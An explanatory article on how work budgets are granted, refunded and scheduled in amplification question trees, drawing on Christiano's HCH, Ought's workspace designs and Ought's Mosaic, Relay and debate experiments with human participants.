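# How compute budgets are divided among subquestions in amplification

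## Why does a tree of questions need a budget?

In AI safety research, amplification means making a worker, either a person or a language model, more capable by letting it put subquestions to copies of itself. The copies may ask subquestions of their own, forming a question tree with the original question at the top and small, quickly answered questions at the bottom. Each question takes minutes of a person's time or calls to a model to answer, so anyone who runs such a tree has to decide how much work it may use and which branches get it. A question's budget is the amount of work that it and everything below it may use.

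The idea comes from Paul Christiano, who developed it for tasks too large for a person to judge directly. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A person's snap judgment may be poor, and finding out how each design works in practice takes a decade. But the person can ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what might go wrong with either. The cost question splits further into construction, maintenance, disruption to the city and how to weigh costs now against costs later. The hope is that enough of these small steps add up to a better judgment than any one person could reach.

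Factored cognition is the research question of whether people can split hard thinking into small, self-contained pieces that add up to a solution. In a talk in May 2018, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a non-profit that worked on the question, described a hard case: a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. Strangers who each spend at most fifteen minutes on it would have to rebuild in writing the concepts and habits that a reader gains from doing the earlier exercises. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* concedes that splitting probably cannot work for everything, since that would mean tasks that now take a person years of learning could be done without it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists which tasks decompose usefully as an open question.

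### HCH, the tree without limits

The simplest version of the tree has no budget. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (2018) imagines a person, Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on forever. Christiano called this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and proposed it as the best way then known to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he acknowledged that it had many problems. In a comment on the post, Rafael Harth described HCH as a family of schemes with two settings, the human and the time each copy gets to think. The time a copy spends waiting for the copies below it doesn't count.

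The circular definition is a problem even if we ignore how much compute it uses, because the recursion may never end. Richard Kennaway raised this in the comments, pointing out that if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh must do the same. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that if Hugh passes the question on unchanged, the result is an infinite series of simulations in which no one works on the question. Vaniver suggested that Hugh answer whatever he can and split the rest, passing along a record of the splits so far so that a copy can notice when A depends on B, B on C, and C on A again. Kennaway suggested a stricter rule, under which Hugh may only ask questions that are smaller than his own by some measure that cannot shrink forever.

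Both remedies depend on every copy following the rule. Christiano accepted that if the copies don't, the definition fails to pick out a single HCH, because several patterns of answers satisfy it and ruling out the bad ones would take work. A cap on the total number of questions is cruder than either rule and cannot make the answer good, but it stops the questions from continuing forever, whatever Hugh does.

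### Workspaces and pointers

Ought defined Hugh's role more concretely. Its worker, H, is a helpful person with a computer science degree, no other special knowledge, and fifteen minutes to work. H sees a workspace containing the question, H's own notes, and the subquestions H has asked, with their answers. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the example of 351 × 5019. H can ask for 300 × 5019, ask for the remaining parts separately, and add up the answers. A different worker handles each subquestion in a new workspace with the same structure, and knows only what the subquestion reveals about the larger problem.

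If workers could only exchange plain text, the scheme would fail on large inputs, because a worker with fifteen minutes can't read a list of a million items. Ought's solution is the pointer, a reference to a piece of data that a worker can either open or pass on unread. A worker can then ask why the protagonist of a book crashed the car and include a pointer to the book instead of its full text. With pointers, a tree of short tasks can run any computer program. Stuhlmüller concluded that if such a tree fails on some problem, it fails because the workers could not find the right program by composing short tasks, not because of a limit on what the tree can compute.

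Language models now work in much the same way. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model can call itself to solve a subtask in an isolated context, then discard the reasoning and return only the final answer to the parent. The paper proves that every computable problem can be split this way, and that splitting can exponentially reduce the context the model must attend to at one time, but this doesn't limit the number of calls.

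In theory, HCH can solve very hard problems, but it may need an enormous number of questions to do so. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* proves that weak HCH, which has no pointers, can in principle solve any problem that a computer can solve in time exponential in the length of the input. The workers trace the computer's run backwards. To find the computer's state at one step, a worker asks a few questions about the step before. Each question is easy to answer, but if workers can't reuse each other's answers, the number of questions at least roughly doubles with each step back, and the run may have exponentially many steps. With pointers, HCH can solve every problem that any algorithm can decide. Both results assume that the tree can ask as many questions as it needs.

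### What the full tree costs

If the workers behave well and each splits its question into q smaller ones, then after d rounds the bottom row holds q^d questions, the leaves of the tree. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies a related method in which AI systems argue over a problem that splits in this way. It gives the same figure for the work needed to visit every leaf, and argues that a better procedure should avoid checking most of the tree.

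A reader of Christiano's post, cousin_it, put numbers on this. Let each person think for one day and ask ten questions of the next level, with ten levels in total. What is the hardest problem such a setup could solve? Counting the person at the top as the first level, the number of workers is

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10^9 = (10^10 − 1) / 9 = 1,111,111,111.

If each worker spends one day, the whole tree takes about three million years of labour. It could still finish in ten days if every worker sent out all ten questions together and the time spent waiting for answers didn't count towards their day. The problem is the total labour, nine tenths of which is done by the billion workers in the bottom row, who cannot pass questions on to anyone else.

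Christiano guessed that this setup was roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if the workers had pointers, but added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe a typical day for the people at each level. No description followed in the thread. The objection seems strong because each worker has only one day, even though a billion days of work would be plenty of time to learn calculus. The guess is still useful as an indication of scale, since even the scheme's inventor, when optimistic, was thinking of more than a billion working days for one enormous piece of thinking.

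Distillation is the proposed way to avoid running a large tree. It trains a fast model to reproduce, in a single call, the answers that a small tree gives. That model then serves as the worker in the next small tree. After n rounds, the model takes the place of a tree of about 2^n workers.

On this plan, the efficiency of any particular tree hardly matters. Stuhlmüller accepted ways of splitting a problem that take exponential amounts of compute, because Ought never meant to run them directly, and Christiano and colleagues asked only that the answers to subquestions help "at all". They trained models on five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, with a hand-written program in the human's place. Their experiments had no budget to divide, because the procedure fixed the number of subquestions in advance and the model in training answered each one directly, without splitting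 it further. The trained models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, but the experiments gave no evidence on whether people can split real problems or how to spread effort unevenly over a tree.

There are good reasons to doubt that distillation works perfectly. If it did, budgets would be a minor matter, affecting only the compute used in training. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) point out in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that one call to a model cannot in general replace an exponential tree of calls to it. In their example, a small neural network fails to learn to multiply large numbers in one step, even when trained on correct answers.

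A recent experiment found the same gap in language models. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) built trees of calls to a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and trained a student model to answer without the tree. The standard tree has thirteen calls. Nine attempt the problem, three each write a new solution from three of those attempts, and the last writes a new solution from those three. The trees' accuracy kept rising as they grew, but the student's did not, and it collapsed once the tree was three levels deep. These trees retry one question many times instead of dividing it into parts, so the result applies to question trees only by analogy. It suggests that we may still have to run the larger trees, which are the most worth imitating.

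Automating most of the workers helps less than it might seem to. Stuhlmüller noted that when the number of steps is exponential, having a machine do 90% of them still leaves too many. In cousin_it's tree, cutting human work tenfold allows exactly one more level.

### Time per worker, depth and total budget

In their exchange, cousin_it and Christiano fixed several quantities at once, which are easy to confuse because they all make the tree "smaller".

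The time limit per worker restricts how much any one person can take in. Ought chose fifteen minutes, while *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* allows anything from fifteen minutes to a day for a worker who may read the material freely. A lower limit reduces the time each call takes but doesn't reduce the number of calls. At fifteen minutes each, the tree would still need the billion workers, and probably more, since each could do less before delegating.

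A depth limit caps how many levels of subquestions a tree can have. Removing one level from the ten-way tree cuts it from 1,111,111,111 workers to 111,111,111. But a depth limit bounds the total only if something also bounds the number of subquestions each worker can ask. If a worker can ask a million, the tree can require a huge number of workers with only two levels.

A total budget limits the number of calls but not the shape of the tree. With 1,111 calls, one could run a complete ten-way tree of four levels, a single chain of 1,111 workers who each improve on the last one's notes, or a tree that is thin nearly everywhere and deep in the one place where the problem is hard. Without a limit on the total, nobody would have to choose among these.

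Ought's notation puts the total budget in the definition of the problem. Write f(x, n) for a procedure that takes a task x and returns a solution after at most n calls to the human H. The simplest procedure uses one call and returns whatever H says:

f(x, n) = H(x).

A chain of three workers, in which each worker sees the task, the number of calls remaining and the previous partial answer, is

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))).

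In a question tree, H can call other workers, who can call workers of their own, as long as the whole tree uses no more than n calls. As n grows without bound, the tree becomes HCH.

Ought wanted a guarantee that, roughly, for any task and any achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of computation is enough for the system to reach that quality. The amount may depend on both the task and the quality, so n could be a thousand for one question and a trillion for another. Ought also considered a more ambitious guarantee, that a single simple f, given enough calls, does at least as well on every task as any other method. It did not regard this as a precise technical question, because judging which of two solutions is better can be as hard as the task itself, and a rival method might have the answers to some tasks built in.

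Even the modest guarantee would be little help in running a tree well, because a procedure that wastes ninety-nine of every hundred calls can still satisfy it with a larger n. Once n is fixed, wasted calls lower the quality of the answer. For finite n, Ought proposed giving each workspace its own budget and letting the worker there, who sees only that one question, decide how much of that budget each subquestion may use.

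## How is a budget handed down, spent and returned?

Ought took its budget rule from ALBA, an earlier scheme of Christiano's. When a worker asks a subquestion, they set the most it may use, called its grant. The answer comes back with the amount actually used, and the system deducts only that amount from the budget of the workspace that asked. The worker therefore keeps whatever the subquestion left unspent, without a separate refund step.

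ALBA was a candidate method for training an AI system that shares its overseer's aims. In *alba*, Christiano wrote it out as a program, with stand-ins for the AI parts, to show precisely how the scheme would work. A worker in this program types commands. The command "ask" creates a new agent, runs it until it replies, and returns the reply, so a worker never has more than one subquestion in progress. This makes budgets easy to track, because the program can settle each grant before the worker makes another.

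### The rule as a procedure

The rule leaves open how to charge for a worker's own effort. The simplest convention is one call per workspace, which gives the following procedure:

```
answer(question, budget):              # budget is at least 1
    left = budget - 1                  # the worker's own call
    while left >= 1 and the worker wants to ask something:
        worker picks a subquestion and a grant, 1 <= grant <= left
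        reply, used = answer(subquestion, grant)
        left = left - used
    return the worker's answer, budget - left
```

No workspace uses more than its budget. A worker at the bottom of the tree, who asks no subquestions, uses one call and has a budget of at least one. Further up, if each of a worker's subquestions stays within its grant, the worker's own workspace stays within its budget too, because no grant is larger than what the worker has left, so no deduction can take the remainder below zero. At the top, this gives the limit Ought wanted, at most n calls for the whole tree, without anyone having to see all of it.

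The rule also prevents the endless recursion that was a problem in HCH. Answering a question uses one call from a worker's budget before the worker can ask anything, so the largest grant a worker can make is one less than their own budget. The budget is a shrinking measure of the kind Kennaway had suggested, and it ends the recursion even if the question never changes. Suppose a worker with 12 calls passes the question on word for word with the largest grant allowed, and every worker below does the same. The grants are 11, 10, 9 and so on, until the twelfth worker has only one call and must answer alone, after eleven calls have been wasted.

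Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line prototype from 2018, shows what can happen without budgets. Once a person had taken an action in a workspace, the program's cache repeated that action whenever an identical workspace came up. If someone responded to a question by asking the same question again, the program could keep asking it forever without further human input. Its developers wrote a special check against such loops and noted that strictly decreasing budgets would make the check unnecessary. The budget has to fall at every level, whether a person or the cache takes the step. If only human actions counted against it, a loop of cached actions would never use it up.

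Budgets would also have made the cache less useful. The remaining budget is part of the workspace, so a workspace with 11 calls left no longer matches an otherwise identical one with 12, and a person has to act in both. Some of Christiano's implementations showed workers only the nearest power of ten, so that 11 and 12 both appeared as 10. A worker with 7 calls left also sees 10 and may try to grant 9 of them, so the program still needs the exact figure to refuse. Ought also considered hiding the number behind a pointer. Workers could ask about the number if they needed it, and the workspaces would otherwise stay identical.

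### Twelve calls for one multiplication

Ought's example of 351 × 5019 is small enough to follow call by call. Suppose the top worker has a budget of 12 calls. It asks for 300 × 5019, then for 51 × 5019, and then for the sum of the two results. The budget figures below are made up for illustration.

| Step | Left before | Grant | Used | Refund | Left after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top worker's own call | 12 | – | 1 | – | 11 |
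| 300 × 5019 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 51 × 5019 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 1,505,700 + 255,969 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The worker on 51 × 5019 has a budget of 6. They ask one worker for 50 × 5019 and another to add 5019 to the result. Including their own call, they use three calls, so the top worker's budget falls by three rather than the six granted. The tree returns 1,761,669 after six calls, with six unspent. If 351 × 5019 had been part of a larger question, those six unspent calls would go back to whoever asked it.

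The three grants add up to 12, although the top worker had only 11 calls to give. This is allowed because refunds from the earlier questions had come back before the worker made the last grant. The worker could have offered everything they had each time, granting 11, then 10, then 7, and the tree would still have used six calls. When a worker asks one question at a time, a large grant leaves fewer calls for later questions only if the worker below uses the extra calls. The main purpose of a tight grant is to prevent this. With a grant of 11, the worker on 300 × 5019 could have used all 11 on needless checks, leaving none for 51 × 5019.

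The budget figure returned with an answer is not very informative. If a subquestion used one call out of four, it may have been easy, or the worker may have given up. Ought proposed a command called "reflect", which gives a worker a pointer to the tree of workspaces. The worker could then ask how much budget the computations in the tree had used, and on what kinds of operation. These questions would be ordinary subquestions, so they would use budget too.

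The same is true of a meta-question, a subquestion about how to approach the task. In its 2018 talk, Ought described a pattern in which a worker first asks what approach to take, then asks for the result of that approach. A larger budget for the first question could radically change the approach. In the multiplication example, the top worker could spend up to six calls on planning and still have the five that the three subquestions need. If it spent all six, the grants would have to be exactly 1, 3 and 1.

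### Asking several questions at once

Human work is slow, so anyone running a large tree will want people to work on different parts at the same time. If each call takes 15 minutes, the multiplication takes 90 minutes when calls run one at a time. It takes 75 minutes if the top worker asks for both products together, because someone can finish 300 × 5019 while the longer branch is still running.

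Deducting only what a subquestion has used, once it has returned, is no longer safe. The top worker has 11 calls left and could grant 11 to each product, since neither grant exceeds what is left when the worker makes it. The tree could then use 23 calls on a budget of 12. To prevent this, the system has to deduct the whole grant when the question goes out, and add the refund when the answer comes back. *mole*, an open-source research agent, does much the same with single model calls: *mole* (2026) reserves budget before each call and settles the account afterwards. At every moment,

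budget = own work + used by finished subquestions + grants still out + free.

With grants of 4 and 6 for the two products, the account is 12 = 1 + 0 + 10 + 1. The system has reserved ten of the eleven remaining calls, so the worker can't yet grant 2 for the addition. When the answer to 300 × 5019 arrives, the account becomes 12 = 1 + 1 + 6 + 4, which leaves four calls free, enough to grant 2 for the addition.

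The delay does no harm here, because nobody can add the products before they exist. It might do harm in Ought's *Patchwork*, where a worker can pass on a pointer to an answer that isn't ready. Only the budget would prevent the top worker from immediately asking for the sum of two unknown products.

Reserving budget can also leave a branch with too few calls. Suppose that 51 × 5019 turns out to need eight calls. If the worker asks it after 300 × 5019 has come back, ten calls are available, so the worker can grant eight. If the worker asks both at once with the same grants as before, the branch stops at six calls, even though the parent has four free. Asking in parallel also prevents the first answer from influencing the second question, a drawback that Ought's *Recursive amplification*, part of a 2022 programming tutorial, points out for language models.

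### While a worker waits

So far the top worker has made one call, however many times they stop to wait for an answer. With real people, someone has to decide what happens to the worker's fifteen minutes during each wait. If the clock keeps running, all the delegated work must finish within those fifteen minutes, which defeats the purpose of delegating. Ought considered three ways to avoid this.

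The simplest way to handle the wait for a subquestion's answer is to stop the clock and let the same person continue when the answer arrives. But the person can keep thinking while they wait, which the time limit is meant to prevent.

Another option is to stop the clock and give the workspace to somebody new after each answer. The new person knows what the last one was thinking only from what is in the workspace, so workers have to leave notes. Ought preferred this.

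In the third approach, the worker starts by writing a small program to combine the answers, then leaves. Nobody has to wait for the answers, but the worker can't reconsider the problem after seeing them.

Bringing in a new person after each answer adds a call to a human, so if n is supposed to limit those calls, the system should count each person's turn against the budget. The top workspace then uses four calls, because one person asks the first question, two more each read an answer and ask the next, and a fourth reads the sum and replies. The workspace for 51 × 5019 uses three. The four workers who only answer use one each, so the total is 11 calls instead of six, just within the budget of 12.

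Under this way of counting, a worker also has to keep part of the budget in reserve. The third person at the top has three calls left before asking for the addition, and can safely grant two. If they granted all three and the addition used them, no budget would be left for anyone to read the sum. Fractal, a current tool for running trees of AI agents, has a similar reserve. In Plasma AI's *Recipes*, the user caps an agent's spending at ten dollars when creating it and sets aside ten per cent for winding down.

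The program option brings the total back to six calls, because the top worker works only once. However, that worker must either choose each grant before seeing any answers or write a formula to set it.

### When the grant was too small

A worker who runs out of budget may have nothing useful to return. This is a problem if other workers are already building on the answer, since one of them may need a number and get a failure message instead. Ought suggested that each subquestion could have two continuations, one for success and one for failure. The system would start on the more likely one and, if that turned out to be wrong, go back and discard the work that depended on it. Processors do something similar when they predict which way a program will branch.

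The parent can also ask again with a larger grant. Suppose the top worker had granted only two calls for 51 × 5019, again counting one call per workspace. The worker there uses one on their own work and one on 50 × 5019, and has none left for the final addition. If the top worker asks the question again from scratch, the new attempt uses three calls, so the branch uses five in all. The top worker could instead reopen the old workspace and add two calls to its grant, one for a person to return to it and one for the addition, so the branch would use four. This saves only one call, but if the first attempt had used a thousand, starting again could mean repeating most of them.

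Ought thought that pointers might recover some of this work even in a system where workspaces never change. A worker could ask the question again with a pointer to the earlier computation, and the new workers could search it for results to reuse, though searching would use some of their budget.

### Workspaces that stay open

Under the basic rule, a workspace closes once its worker has replied. Ought was concerned that this relies too much on each person, because a careless answer or a bad split near the top can spoil the whole result and nobody gets a chance to repair it. Its alternative was to keep every workspace open. A question such as how many cars there are in the United States starts with the answer "I don't know", and successive workers each make a small improvement, or pass if they can't see one. The system marks a workspace as stale, meaning that somebody needs to look at it again,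 when the answer to one of its subquestions changes or when a worker in the parent workspace rewords its question.

Ought offered only a "best guess" at how budgets would work in this setting. Workers could use a workspace's budget to improve that workspace, or pass some of it on to subquestions. A subquestion would start with a small grant, which its parent could top up later. The top-up would mark the subquestion's workspace as stale, so that a worker would return to it and use the extra budget. A parent could therefore see a first answer produced on a small budget before deciding which subquestions should get more. Workspaces could also return any budget they didn't need.

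The total budget still can't be exceeded under this scheme, because top-ups and returns only move budget up and down the tree without creating more. When to return unused budget is less clear. Under the basic rule, the amount used is final once the answer comes back. But an open workspace has an answer before anyone has done any work, and that answer can keep improving as long as the workspace receives more budget. Somebody has to decide that the rest of its budget would be more useful elsewhere, and a worker who sees only one question can't easily judge that.

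Corrections can also arrive after a workspace has returned its budget. Suppose the top workspace and the one for 51 × 5019 have both returned their leftover calls, and then someone finds an error in 50 × 5019. The correction makes the workspace for 51 × 5019 stale, which in turn makes the top workspace stale. Each needs at least one more call, and neither has any left. They could have kept some in reserve, but those calls would have gone unused if no correction came.

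Ought published these ideas in March 2018. It then chose a combination that included open workspaces as its best guess at a practical system. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces* describes that system and lists "How should budgets work?" among its open questions. The paper also says that the proposal was not fully worked out, and expresses doubt that even the worked-out part was the right choice.

### Depth limits and shared pools

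With a depth limit, there is no need to estimate how much budget a subquestion will need, or to reserve or refund any. In the code of Ought's *Recursive amplification*, each question comes with a depth. At depth 0, the model answers directly. At any greater depth, the model first writes subquestions, the program answers them all in parallel at one depth less, and the model then answers the original question given those answers.

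However, the depth limit gives only coarse control over the number of calls. If the model always writes five subquestions in one call, depth 1 takes 7 calls, depth 2 takes 37 and depth 3 takes 187. Every branch also gets the same depth. In the multiplication example, 51 × 5019 needs another level and 300 × 5019 doesn't, but at depth 2 the model would write subquestions for both. Calls saved on an easy branch don't go to a harder one. An exercise in the tutorial is to let the model decide whether to answer or ask another subquestion, and to see how deep it goes without a limit.

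Another approach is to let the whole tree draw on one budget. Docker's *Budget*, the documentation for a current tool that runs AI agents, describes a ceiling of this kind on money, tokens or time. The tool charges every agent's work to the same account and stops the run when it crosses the ceiling. A branch can use calls that another branch doesn't need, so in the parallel multiplication, 51 × 5019 could have had its eight calls. But a branch can also use up budget that another branch does need, and the agents that spend fastest get the most. Docker's tool also lets users set named budgets for particular agents, which partly prevents this.

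### Who picks the next workspace?

If workers ask one question at a time and workspaces close after a reply, only one workspace at a time is waiting for a worker. If questions run in parallel or workspaces stay open, many may be waiting, and a scheduler has to choose among them. The workers can't make this choice because each sees only one workspace.

A scheduler can replace grants. It picks a workspace, someone makes one contribution there, it picks again, and after n contributions everything stops. Each branch's share of the budget is then the number of times the scheduler picked it. Ought noted that cycling through all the workspaces repeatedly might be enough if the only aim is to reach a good answer eventually. With a limited number of contributions, the order could matter a lot, since a scheduler that takes workspaces in turn picks a finished multiplication as often as an unfinished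 one.

Mosaic, Ought's web app for experiments with question trees, initially had no way to divide work between users, and Ought planned to have a human manager assign tasks to about five participants. According to Ought's *Foundations*, a later progress report, this was harder for the manager than expected, and an automatic scheduler took over. The scheduler kept two people from working on the same workspace, spread the work evenly over the top-level questions, and made sure that subquestions were finished before their parents. None of these rules depended on which question would benefit most from more work. Mosaic also had budgets, measured in time, which a worker could spend or pass on to subquestions. The budgets limited how much work a branch could receive, and the scheduler decided when the branch received it.

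Ought thought the most natural long-run approach was to let the question-answering system do its own scheduling, by asking questions such as which workspace to show next to a particular user. This could allow far more judgment than a fixed rule does, because workers could look into the state of the tree before deciding. But the scheduling would also use calls. If each choice takes one call, 12 calls cover six choices and six pieces of work, which is exactly enough for the multiplication. If each choice takes three, 12 calls cover only three pieces of work. The scheduling questions may have subquestions that also need scheduling, so at some level a simple fixed rule has to take over.

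Ought saw a similar danger in any system that reasons about its own computations. Such reasoning is useful only in large trees, but it may also need a large tree to work. If it needs a larger tree than people can manage without it, the system can never get started. Scheduling by questions was only a plan when Ought began its experiments with Mosaic, so the participants worked under the fixed scheduler.

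## What happened when people worked under these budgets?

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions, about one a week, in which people answered questions in Mosaic under time budgets. Each session had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI (a non-profit that researches AI risk) and similar organisations. The participants spent about 50 hours in total, including some time discussing strategy and giving feedback. Ought (2018) spent about as many participant-hours on another experiment, Relay, in which people worked one after another and had no budget to divide.

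In six of the seven Mosaic sessions, the participants answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In the second session, the group worked on five exam questions and built a separate tree for each. Ought generally allowed 90 seconds per workspace, instead of the fifteen minutes it had originally planned.

### Minutes became hours

A question that one person could answer in 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when the group split it up. Because the sessions lasted an hour, the participants solved only a few of the problems they attempted. Ought thought they could have solved many or even all of them with more time.

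Splitting a question may not always take twelve times as much effort. Ought gave the figure without separating elapsed time from labour, and the two differ when several people work on one tree. The participants were still learning how to split questions, and they were compared with a person who simply reads the passage and answers. Before the sessions, Ought (2018) had hoped to compare isolated workers with one person who does the entire breakdown alone. That would have separated the effort of writing out every step from the effort added by keeping workers ignorant of the larger problem, but Ought's results from the sessions include no such comparison.

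The scheduler may also have contributed to the small number of finished problems, because it spread the work evenly over the top-level questions. As an invented example, suppose seven people work for an hour on five questions that each need two hours of labour. An even spread gives each question 84 minutes, so the group finishes none of them. If the group had worked on only three questions, it could have finished them all with an hour of labour to spare. An even spread may still have been sensible for Ought, which wanted to see how people split many different questions.

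### Should a worker return unused time?

In its early internal trials, Ought told participants to hold back, for instance by not using all the available time and not opening too many pointers. It later dropped these rules to simplify participation, and let people do whatever Mosaic allowed. This left open what a worker should do with time that a subquestion didn't seem to need. Some might use it all to improve the answer, while others might return it for use elsewhere. Participants proposed norms, which Ought collected in a shared strategies document, but by the end of the year they did not consistently endorse or follow any of them.

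The norm affects how much a parent can safely grant. Suppose a worker has 12 minutes for two subquestions. One needs four minutes and the other needs eight, but the worker can't tell which is which. If people return what they don't need, the worker can grant eight minutes to whichever subquestion comes first. If it is the easy one, four minutes come back and the other subquestion can have eight. If it is the hard one, the remaining four minutes are enough. But if people use everything they receive, an easy first subquestion uses up all eight minutes and leaves only four for the hard one. A worker who doesn't know what to expect might grant six minutes to each, which is too little for the hard subquestion if it comes first.

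It isn't obvious that people should return time whenever they can. They can't see whether anyone else needs it more, and a few leftover seconds may be too little for others to use.

The sessions can't show which norm works better, because Ought didn't assign different norms to comparable groups. It also didn't report any experiment comparing ways of splitting a budget, such as equal shares against shares chosen by the workers. Ought called the sessions exploratory, meaning they were for learning how to run such experiments, not for testing whether factored cognition works. Stuhlmüller later commented that the setup had changed a lot from week to week and that the participants knew the research background. He thought it would have been a mistake to stop refining the setup and run larger experiments.

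Ought tentatively judged that factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard. It was confident that its participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. But it thought the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

### Limiting characters instead of minutes

The 90-second limit made people split questions, since nobody could do much alone in that time. But it made them frantic, and Ought suspected that the rush made the problems harder than necessary. Ought became more optimistic about limiting bandwidth, the amount of text that goes into and out of a workspace. A typical limit would be 400 characters. The last of the seven sessions had no time limit.

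A character limit keeps each piece of work small without rushing the worker. Someone who can read only 400 characters can't read a whole exam passage, so they have to ask somebody else about the rest. But they can still think carefully about what to ask and what the answer means.

Like a time limit per worker, a character limit doesn't cap the total amount of work. It may restrict how many subquestions fit into one workspace, but it doesn't limit how many levels the tree has.

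### Oracles

Because runs took so long, Ought added oracles, participants with unlimited budgets and full background information. An oracle answers a subquestion directly, so nobody has to build the tree below it. Suppose an exam question splits into finding a sentence in the passage, looking up a word and working out why the author changed their mind. If everyone agrees that people could break down the first two tasks further, an oracle can do them in a minute, and the other participants can spend their time on the author's reasons.

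The oracles were to answer the subquestions that would provide the least evidence about whether decomposition works. Those subquestions could still matter to the answer. The sentence in the passage may be essential, for example, even if the experimenters would learn nothing from watching people search for it. A session with oracles can show whether people can split the hard part of a question if the rest goes well, but not how much work the whole tree would take or how its workers would have divided a budget among all the branches.

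### Relay, where nobody divided a budget

Ought's Relay experiment ran from September to November 2018. A participant spent ten minutes on a programming puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems, and then passed their notes and code to someone new. This is the chain of workers in Ought's notation, where the only budget is the number of turns a problem receives and nobody decides how much time a subquestion should get.

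At the end of 2018, Ought counted 98 sign-ups and 281 attempts on 40 problems, totaling about 47 hours. Participants had solved four of the problems. An attempt here is a single ten-minute turn, since 281 such turns come to just under 47 hours. A 2020 count gives 103 volunteers and 48 hours, but the same 40 problems and four solutions. The small differences might only reflect a later cut-off date.

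Solving only four of 40 problems is weaker evidence against the relay than it seems. Problems received seven turns on average, or 70 minutes of work, and fifteen received fewer than five turns. One player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes, so many problems received no more work than a single person might have needed, and each new player had to spend part of their turn catching up. Some players could not have solved the problems even alone, so it is harder to attribute the failures to the relay.

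Extra turns did not always help. On one problem, a chain of 41 players worked for almost seven hours without reaching the answer. One line of code still contained a mistake when the last player finished. The program had become so large that the mistake was difficult to find in ten minutes. In another case, players got the right answer in three turns.

Participants could spend most of a turn catching up. One recalled opening a ten-page document that had no clear next step and took the full ten minutes to read. The same person made the most progress when an earlier participant had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Ought found that groups did better when people used part of their turn to prepare for the next one, by tidying the notes or restating the problem more simply. Participants usually needed several attempts to get a feel for this. In a question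 tree too, part of every grant goes to understanding the question, so a small grant may leave almost nothing for answering it.

Relay and Mosaic don't show whether chains use a budget better than trees. The problems, time limits and participants all differed, and neither experiment tested both chains and trees.

### One branch at a time

In March 2019, Ought switched from splitting up the work of answering a question to splitting up the work of judging an answer. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that answering interesting questions required extremely large trees. In the new experiments, two experts, one honest and one trying to mislead, read a whole music album review and gave competing answers to a question about it. A judge, who could read at most 650 characters, had to decide which answer was the honest one.

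The judge could ask the experts up to six questions. For each one, the experts again gave competing answers, and a new judge chose between them in the same way. The process ended only when judges chose without asking anything further. One strategy, from Christiano and William Saunders, was to use the first of the six questions to ask the experts what procedure to follow. Ought didn't consider any of the strategies sufficient on its own.

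The limit of six applied to each judge, not to the whole tree, so the trees still grew too large. In an extreme case, a tree ran for more than two months without deciding the original question. By then it had 42 subquestions, and 22 people had worked on 195 assignments. Ought also wanted several people to do each piece of work and vote on the result, because even skilled participants made mistakes. This would have increased the work needed for every question in the tree.

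So that people could finish the trees, Ought introduced a rule called Most Interesting Branch, under which the two experts agree on a single path to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else. If every judge asks six questions, three levels of a full tree contain 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 subquestions. A single path has at most 18, because only one of the six questions at each level leads to further questions.

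This rule gives one branch the whole budget and the others nothing. It can work if the experts know where their disagreement matters most, which is plausible because both have read the whole text. A worker in an ordinary question tree has read only their own workspace and has no opponent to object if they choose the wrong branch. Ought introduced the rule so that trees would finish, and did not report whether judges chose correctly more often with it.

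### Fixed depths and a fixed number of characters

For its next experiment, Ought (2020) set the depth of every tree in advance, so workers had no budgets to pass down. One expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and built an argument for the claim. Another expert picked quotations that might undermine the argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttals. At depth 2, the argument had subclaims, each with its own quotations, and judges assessed one step at a time without seeing the others.

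Ought analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. A claim counted as true only if the judges thought every step in its argument was likely to be valid. At depth 0, the judges did no better than chance. Ought then chose the settings at each depth that recognised the most true claims while keeping false alarms rare. With these settings, accuracy was 65% at depth 1 and 69% at depth 2. But depth 2 used about 32 judgments per argument, compared with seven at depth 1, and the gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

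There are other reasons to be cautious about the gain. Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and accuracy at depth 2 fell to 59% and 55% with two other settings. Some judges at depth 2 also saw more text than those at depth 1. In its 2022 *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, Ought recalled that findings from its early experiments had seemed brittle and had depended heavily on the choice of task. When an experiment failed, it was hard to know whether the method was at fault or the task was a bad test of it.

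The number of judgments per step also varied. Ought required at least four for each step and collected more on some, partly to keep participants supplied with work. It wasn't trying to direct more judgments to the steps that needed them. One invalid step was enough to reject a claim, so once the judges had settled that a step failed, Ought could have stopped collecting judgments on the other steps and used the remaining ones on arguments that were still undecided.

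Some arguments also needed larger trees than others. Among the 12 true claims that the judges wrongly rejected in one analysis, Ought attributed six partly to evidence that was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. For example, two paragraphs of description in a review might show that a film is good without ever stating it, and no short quotation would convey this. Ought suggested deeper trees for such claims. If depth is fixed, every claim would then get a deeper tree, including those that a single quotation could settle.

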